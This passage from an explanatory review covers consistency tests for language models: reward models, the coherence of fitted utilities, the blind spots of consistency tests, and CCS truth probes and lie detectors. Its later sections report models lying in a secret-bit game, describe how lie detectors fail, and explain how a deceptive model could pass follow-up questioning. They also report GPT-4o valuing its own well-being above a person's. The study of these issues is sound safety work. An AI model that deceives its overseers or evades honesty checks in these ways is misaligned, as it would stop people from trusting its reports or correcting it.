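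Crome trains the reward model to ignore features such as length and polish by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question. For example, two explanations of photosynthesis are both useless as answers to a question about mortgages, so the reward model learns to score them equally. This avoids a weakness of paraphrases, which can accidentally change an answer's content as well as its style.

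Starting from Gemma 2 9B, the version of Crome that compares answers in pairs was right on 87.8% of RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for an earlier method for improving robustness. Crome also did best on 21 of 23 changes in a reconstruction of reWordBench. With Qwen2.5 7B, its lead over the earlier method on RewardBench was only about one point.

When the reward models each chose the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary model's in 21.9%, with ties in the rest. Excluding ties, Crome won about two thirds of the cases, and that share was about the same with only four answers.

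In a comparison of training methods, models trained partly on examples of what to ignore did better than a model trained only on answers that had been made better or worse. Both kinds of example therefore seem to help.

### Preferences that fit one scale

A language model can also choose between outcomes directly, for example between receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. Its choices fit a single scale of value, called a utility function, if they satisfy two conditions:

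- Completeness: for any two outcomes, the model prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z.

If the set of outcomes is finite, these conditions make it possible to assign each outcome x a number U(x) so that the model prefers x to y exactly when U(x) is greater than U(y).

Suppose an agent breaks transitivity by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. It owns A and will pay $1 for any swap it likes. A trader offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B. The agent accepts all three swaps and ends up with A again, but $3 poorer. The trader can repeat this until the agent runs out of money. This is called a "money pump", and it is analogous to a Dutch book, which exploits inconsistent probabilities. It only works on an agent that acts on its preferences and doesn't see what the trader is doing, so a model that only answers a questionnaire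 loses no money.

A third condition, the expected-utility property, requires the utility of a gamble to equal the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If $100 has a utility of 10 and $0 has a utility of 0, a gamble with an even chance of each must have a utility of 5.

### Utility Engineering

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested these conditions on 23 language models with 500 outcomes, including "You receive a kayak" and an asteroid impact that devastates Earth. Each prompt described two outcomes and required the model to answer "A" or "B". The team generally asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

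Because the answers varied, they gave each outcome a range of utilities with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 0.6 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model should choose x about 80% of the time. The team fitted these numbers to some of the choices and checked how well they predicted the others.

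The predictions were more accurate for larger models. The largest models had cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples, compared with 25% for coin flips. More capable models also came closer to satisfying the expected-utility property. In questions with free-form answers, the largest models named the outcome with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

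*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and the models passed the transitivity checks. But the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behavior.

### Do the preferences survive new questions?

A model's stated preferences may depend on how a tester asks about them. Mazeika and colleagues checked this for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by changing the language, phrasing, punctuation and option labels. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated.

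Option order was a bigger problem, because some models always answered "A" or always answered "B" when a choice was close, whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and averaging over both orders turns it into a 50% preference. They point out that averaging makes the utilities fit much better, but it would also improve the fit if a bias toward one letter were hiding real preferences. Averaging also removes a contradiction that an invariance test would count as a failure.

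But order and wording don't explain all the inconsistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) kept the prompt and the order fixed and tested a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a model that chooses x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time must choose x over z at least 80% of the time. Every model tested broke this rule significantly, and no single ranking with random noise could account for it. Fitted utilities can still predict choices well, because a ranking can predict 94% of choices and miss a pattern in the other 6%.

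*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests models' estimates of how much a person would pay, instead of choices. If a model estimates that a person would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also estimate that the person would pay $10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. The models' answers violated this kind of rule so much that no single utility function could summarize them faithfully.

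Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) make the most direct challenge in *Incoherent Values?*. In their monotonicity test, improving an outcome must not make a model less likely to choose it. They took 100 outcomes from Utility Engineering and turned each into a "ladder" of seven versions, from worst to best. A recession, for example, could become milder at each step. They compared each version with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. A ladder passed against an outcome only if the model chose each version at least as often as the version one step worse.

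On average, the 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of the time. The table shows the results for the three sizes of GPT-5.4.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model was not the most consistent, contrary to the trend in Utility Engineering. Reasoning helped all three models but lowered the score of another, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time.

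The pass rate is hard to interpret because one small dip in seven win rates counts as a failure. The version of GLM-4.5 without chat training passed only 10.1% of the time, yet a curve that never changes direction fitted its win rates closely (R² of 0.964). Its win rates came directly from the network's probabilities, so even a tiny dip counted.

A model can also pass by ignoring the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but showed a significant trend across the seven steps in only 58% of cases, the lowest share. A flat win rate may be reasonable if the other outcome is far better or far worse than all seven steps, but the model may also be insensitive to the change.

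Ajayi and colleagues found lower consistency on religion and personal freedom than on the protection of life and species. They suggest that the models have learned the disagreements in their training data. The evidence for this is limited, because only one of the 100 ladders concerned religion and only three concerned personal freedom.

### From theorems to tests and penalties

Each of these tests checks only some consequences of having a utility function. Andrews proposes using representation theorems, which state exactly when some utility function or probability distribution fits a set of choices. If a set of answers passes such a test, no other test of the same answers could show them to be irrational by that standard. Like the guaranteed betting profit, the size of a violation can be measured without labels and used as a penalty in training.

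For preferences, he uses a theorem about shopping by the economist Sydney Afriat. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on apples and bread. On Monday, apples cost $1 and bread $2, and it buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. On Tuesday, apples cost $2 and bread $1, and it buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only $8, so Monday's choice implies that the model prefers Monday's basket, while Tuesday's choice implies the opposite.

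No utility function that always values more food fits both choices. Afriat's theorem guarantees that such a function fits a set of purchases whenever the set contains no contradiction of this kind, either between two baskets or through a longer chain of them.

To measure the violation, the tester shrinks the budgets in these comparisons until the contradiction disappears. Here, the budgets must shrink to 80% of their original size, because each rejected basket cost 80% of the budget. The penalty is the remaining 20%, or 0.2.

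Andrews derives a similar penalty from a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito about investments whose payoffs depend on uncertain events. The penalty tests whether one set of beliefs and one utility function together explain all the choices. A model could have coherent probabilities and consistent preferences but fail this test because it doesn't use its probabilities when it chooses.

The paper contains proofs but no experiments, so Andrews reviews other people's results. Yiting Chen, Tracy Xiao Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 shopping problems like the one above. On average, the budgets had to shrink by less than 0.3% to make its choices consistent, which is less than for people in comparable experiments. But the problems involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, which left little room for contradictions. Andrews found no study that applied the investment test to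 a language model.

He recommends giving the model a fixed role, such as a shopper with a family, for each set of questions, because a language model can play many characters who may reasonably want different things.

### Coherent but bad, and incoherent but reasonable

Reversing all of a model's preferences would not change how transitive they are or whether they satisfy the expected-utility property. These tests therefore can't distinguish a preference for preventing wars from a preference for starting them.

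In a less extreme case from Utility Engineering, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to GPT-4o's utilities for different numbers of lives saved in each country. The curves implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. These exchange rates come from many separate choices, and the model may deny such preferences when asked directly. But if the fitted utilities are right, the problem is what GPT-4o values, and making its choices more consistent would not correct it.

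Mazeika and colleagues therefore tried to change the preferences themselves. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose as a simulated assembly of US citizens would, which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6% on new questions. Another language model played the citizens, so the result doesn't show agreement with real people.

Some departures from these conditions may be reasonable. A person may have no settled preference between a career in law and one in music, and an extra $100 in salary for the lawyer might not decide the matter, as it would if the person were exactly indifferent. A model forced to answer "A" or "B" cannot express this kind of incomplete preference.

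Unknown probabilities can also justify breaking the expected-utility property. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color wins. No single probability for red in the second urn explains this, because red and black would each need a probability below 50%.

One explanation is that such a person considers a range of possibilities, say from 30 to 70 red balls, and judges each bet by its worst case. Andrews notes that some people might want an AI system to show this caution when it faces real uncertainty. A penalty based on standard expected utility would train the system not to show it, but economists have developed tests for weaker sets of rules that allow this caution.

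## Errors that pass every consistency test

When a program converts miles to kilometers, converting the total of two distances should give the same result as converting each distance and adding the results. Every program that multiplies by a fixed number obeys this rule, including one that multiplies by 1.5 instead of 1.609. Checking one known conversion would reveal this mistake, even though testing the rule on a million pairs of distances would not.

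A program can satisfy every relation a tester has chosen and still be wrong, because an incorrect program can have the properties that a correct one must have. Let F be the set of all functions that satisfy the chosen relations. The true function belongs to F. If a faulty system computes another function in F, it passes every test derived from those relations. To expose the fault, the tester needs a new relation that the faulty function breaks or outside information, such as a known answer.

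### Coherent forecasters that are wrong

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes both negation and paraphrase tests. It fails if we also require that the probabilities of three candidates, exactly one of whom must win, sum to 100%, because its answers sum to 150%.

Checking forecasts against the rules of probability cannot expose a forecaster that is certain of a single false scenario. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster that is certain all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. It assigns probability 1 to every event in its scenario and 0 to every other event. These probabilities form a valid distribution, so they stay coherent whatever events the tester adds.

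In the stock experiment, a forecaster that was always certain the next day's return would fall in the highest of the four ranges would have ranked first for coherence, because the guaranteed betting profit against it is 0, lower than for any of the 15 models. But whenever the return falls in another range, this forecaster is completely wrong about the 8 of the 14 events that include exactly one of the predicted and actual ranges. If the return reaches the highest range one day in six, its Brier score is 5/6 × 8/14, or about 0.48, compared with 0.2157 for the least accurate of the 15 models.

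### Which chart-reading errors survive

*Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) identifies exactly which errors a given test misses in models that answer questions about charts. A common test redraws the chart in another style and checks that the answer stays the same. A model that adds 3 to every value passes, because it adds 3 in every style.

So Khanbayov and Kurban also change the data and check whether the model's answer changes by the right amount. The table shows how this works for a bar with a true value of 10. The tester calculates the expected answers from the model's first answer, so they don't need to know the true value.

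| Error | Original chart | Data doubled | 5 added to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 3 | 13 | 23, expected 26: caught | 18, expected 18: missed |
| Doubles the value | 20 | 40, expected 40: missed | 30, expected 25: caught |
| Always answers 10 | 10 | 10, expected 20: caught | 10, expected 15: caught |

In general, let e(a) be the model's answer when the true answer is a, and let φ be the change that an edit makes to the true answer. The model answers e(φ(a)) for the edited chart, while the test expects φ(e(a)). The error escapes exactly when

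e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a)).

The functions e and φ commute, meaning that their order makes no difference: e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a)). If the edit changes only the style, φ leaves the answer unchanged, so both sides equal e(a). Every error that is the same in all styles therefore passes the test.

Many reading errors have the form e(a) = αa + β. For these, doubling the data leaves a gap of size |β| between the actual and expected answers, and adding 5 leaves a gap of size 5|α − 1|. Both gaps are zero only if α = 1 and β = 0, which is a correct reading, so the two edits together catch every error of this form. Neither edit catches them all alone.

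Mixed-up labels are harder to catch. A model that always mistakes bar A for B and B for A passes a test that swaps those two labels. If A is the tallest bar, the model answers B. After the swap it answers A, as the test expects. Shifting every label one place along a cycle exposes this confusion. With six labels, there are 720 ways to match true labels to reported ones. Of these, 48 pass the swap test and 6 pass the cycle test, including the correct match in each case. The cycle test passes fewer matches than the swap test only when there are at least five labels.

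On 150 charts with six labels, the swap caught 5.3% of label errors and the cycle caught 44.0%, which is good evidence for using the cycle. Khanbayov and Kurban regard this eightfold gain as confirming their prediction, because 48/6 is 8, but the match is probably a coincidence. The 48 and 6 count the errors that escape the swap and the cycle, not the errors they catch. If every mix-up were equally likely and the tester checked every label, the swap would catch about 93% and the cycle about 99%.

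They also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 900 generated charts. It gave 97 wrong answers that stayed largely the same when the team restyled the chart. A score based mainly on data edits flagged 53.6% of these errors, at a threshold that also flagged 14% of correct answers. Asking the same question repeatedly, which was tested on a third of the charts, flagged 23% at the same false-alarm rate. Scaling the data exposed 57 of the 64 errors it applied to, while swapping labels exposed 2 of 31. In 28 of the 97 cases, no edit exposed the error.

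### Planting faults to judge a set of relations

When nobody can calculate the blind spot, a tester can estimate it by planting known faults in a system and counting how many the relations catch. Hughes did this with eight broken search trees. Of the three faults in the table above, restyling catches none, each data edit catches two, and the two edits together catch all three.

The count also shows which relations are redundant. Khanbayov and Kurban cite a 2026 proof by Meng Li and colleagues that finding the smallest set of relations to catch every fault on a list is as hard as set cover, a standard problem with no known fast solution.

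The usefulness of a detection rate depends on which faults were planted. Swapping labels exposed 6.5% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers that were stable across styles, but 52.5% of InternVL2-8B's. Both models were tested with the same relation but made different mistakes. A 2011 study of classifiers found nearly the reverse of the chart results, with relabeling catching the most faults and scaling among the fewest.

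It helps to plant faults in the same proportions as real ones. Khanbayov and Kurban sorted 200 wrong answers by hand and found 151 numerical errors and 49 label mix-ups. Their edits caught 92.1% of the numerical errors but only 29.8% of the mix-ups, or about 77% overall. A tester who had planted only numerical errors would have expected to catch 92%.

Testers should also run the relations on a system known to be correct, as Peng and Nair did with a conventional power-grid solver, because a relation can catch every planted fault just by raising many false alarms. Even then, the detection rate is weak evidence of how well the relations catch faults that nobody has imagined. For example, before researchers discovered KataGo's weakness, a tester would have had no reason to plant an error about rings.

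### Searching for beliefs inside a network

A network may hold correct information that its answers don't express. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses a consistency rule as a training goal to look for such information. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It records the network's internal activity for each text, then subtracts the average activity for all texts with the same ending to remove the effect of the words "Yes" and "No" themselves.

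CCS next trains a probe that converts the activity into a number between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. The training uses no correct answers. If p₊ is the number for "Yes" and p₋ the number for "No", the probe minimizes

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term makes the two numbers sum to 1. The second rules out the easy solution of answering 0.5 to everything.

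Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for a bias toward one option, and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in the prompt to mislead the models. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS did not get worse. However, a probe with true and false reversed can satisfy the formula equally well. The team chose whichever of the two versions scored better, which requires some correct answers, though they also proposed a way to choose without any.

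In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the formula has a much larger blind spot. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. The two numbers sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the penalty is 0, the lowest possible. In the animal example, this probe answers "yes" to exactly the questions that mention an animal. If h is instead 1 when the true answer is "yes" and 0 when it is "no", the penalty is also 0, so the formula gives no reason to prefer the truthful probe.

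A second proof starts from any existing probe. Replacing p₊ and p₋ with 1 − p₊ and 1 − p₋ reverses the probe's answer to a question. The sum of the two values stays as far from 1 as before, so if the second term is symmetric between 0 and 1, the whole penalty is unchanged. Reversing the answers to selected questions can therefore produce any set of answers with the same penalty.

These proofs show that misleading probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a simple probe can represent them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes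 predicted her opinion.

Readers commenting on Farquhar, Varma and colleagues' online post about the paper questioned the first result. Both texts in a pair end in the same added word, so a probe that detected only this word would give them the same number and get a high penalty. One reply was that the network also represents the combination of the added word and the answer, which differs between the two texts. Subtracting the averages doesn't remove this combination.

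### Replies and later evidence

Burns argued that a network would contain only a few features that behave like beliefs, so researchers could check each one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a language model can represent the beliefs of many people and groups, all of which may obey the same rules. In their post, they give a probability above 95% that CCS will not directly help to align AI systems, and 70% that consistency-based methods like it will not in general.

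Other papers tried to repair or explain the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) normalizes the model's activations separately within clusters of similar examples, so that a prominent but irrelevant feature has less influence. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that the reported failures of truth probes on negated statements depend more on the language model than on the probe.

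Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, agree that any yes-or-no feature should get complementary values. They argue that CCS works when the two texts differ in only one such feature. On nine datasets, its accuracy ranged from 100% to about chance. On the five where it worked well, training without the requirement that the two probabilities sum to 1 still gave 81% to 100%, while training with only that requirement gave 60% to 70%. The requirement therefore contributed little to the method's success.

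These methods were still unreliable in 2026, when Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested CCS and several alternatives on harder datasets in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, because people would apply these methods where they have no correct answers to check the results against.

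Training a probe on correct answers removes only some of the ambiguity. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) had models play a game in which they tell a secret bit (0 or 1) to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. With an ally, the true answer and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies could be tracking either. In one model, when a probe trained this way was tested on rivals, the chance that it ranked a random case where the bit is 1 above a random case where it is 0 was 0.006, so its ranking was almost perfectly reversed.

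A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same internal activity, so that activity still contained the information. This probe also had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt states the secret, it may just have read a stored copy.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found the same kind of confusion in eight earlier probes, each of which failed at least one of their tests. In one test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. All but one of the probes then tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful, and the exception usually had true and false reversed anyway. The team's own probe, trained partly on examples where truth and instructions conflict, passed every test. But on the model Gemma 4, an earlier probe passed all three tests for specific confusions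 and still scored only 0.171 on false answers given in role-play. There are probably other confusions that nobody has tested for.

### Consistency as evidence of honesty

An honest witness can answer follow-up questions from memory, while a liar has to invent answers that fit together. If this also holds for AI models, asking many related questions in separate sessions could expose a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues cite a 2023 method that detects a model's lies from its answers to unrelated follow-up questions. This gives some support for using follow-up questions, but it doesn't show that lies lead to contradictions, because the questions are unrelated.

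Lying is easier with a complete false worldview, which can supply answers to follow-up questions much as the facts do for an honest speaker. Von Klinski and colleagues had three models play characters such as an ancient astronomer who believes the Sun circles the Earth. For each of 15 characters, they collected about 100 questions that all three models answered falsely, in line with the character's beliefs. But they discarded questions on which any model broke character, and did not test whether a model's answers contradicted each other.

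In Jayabahu's game, a model trained with rewards lied to the rival in every test. To lie, it only had to reverse one bit, and the reversed answers still satisfy the negation rule. Asking the same question as an ally and as a rival would expose the lie, because the answer depends on who is asking, but a model that told everyone the same lie would pass this test too.

A capable model could also imitate an honest but mistaken one. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a model might represent an almost identical agent that is wrong only about the point in question. Answers from that agent's perspective could pass nearly every follow-up test.

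Contradictions are also weak evidence of lying, because models often contradict themselves without any apparent reason to deceive. OpenAI's o1-mini gave contradictory probabilities for an event and its opposite more than half the time. If honest models passed a set of follow-up questions 60% of the time and lying models 50%, a pass would multiply the odds that a model is honest by only 1.2, and a failure would multiply them by 0.8. Neither von Klinski and colleagues nor Jayabahu measured these rates, so their studies don't show how much a real test would change the odds.

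### Training a model to pass

Training a model to satisfy a set of relations pushes it toward F, the set of functions that satisfy them, but not toward the true function within F. Which function it learns depends on its other training goals and on which solution is easiest to learn. In a small-scale example, CCS trains a probe on a consistency rule, and the probe often finds the most prominent feature instead of the truth. Correcting forecasts for consistency can have a similar result. ArbitrageForecaster's negation patch reduced violations of the negation rule but made the forecasts less accurate.

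The most encouraging evidence comes from internal coherence maximization, a method that labels statements true or false so that the labels are logically consistent and a language model can predict each label from the others. According to Canavan and colleagues, its developers found that with a small training set, training a model on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones. Canavan and colleagues tested a method that produces similar labels but needs less computation. When asked about factual correctness, it also sorted the political statements mainly by political leaning. They did not train models on the labels, so the effect of such mistakes on a trained model remains unknown.

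Training can also break a test without targeting it. Jayabahu cites a study in which four models were trained to solve tasks with checkable answers. This training never used the deception probe, but the probe's average score on other kinds of tasks fell to 0.376, which is worse than guessing. As the game with allies and rivals shows, such a low score doesn't prove that the network no longer represents the truth.

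Developers can partly guard against this by withholding some relations from training. A model trained on negation and paraphrase could learn to answer 50% to everything, but it would then fail a withheld test of conditional probabilities. Only known answers or actual outcomes could expose a model that had become certain of one false scenario, because it would pass the withheld tests too.
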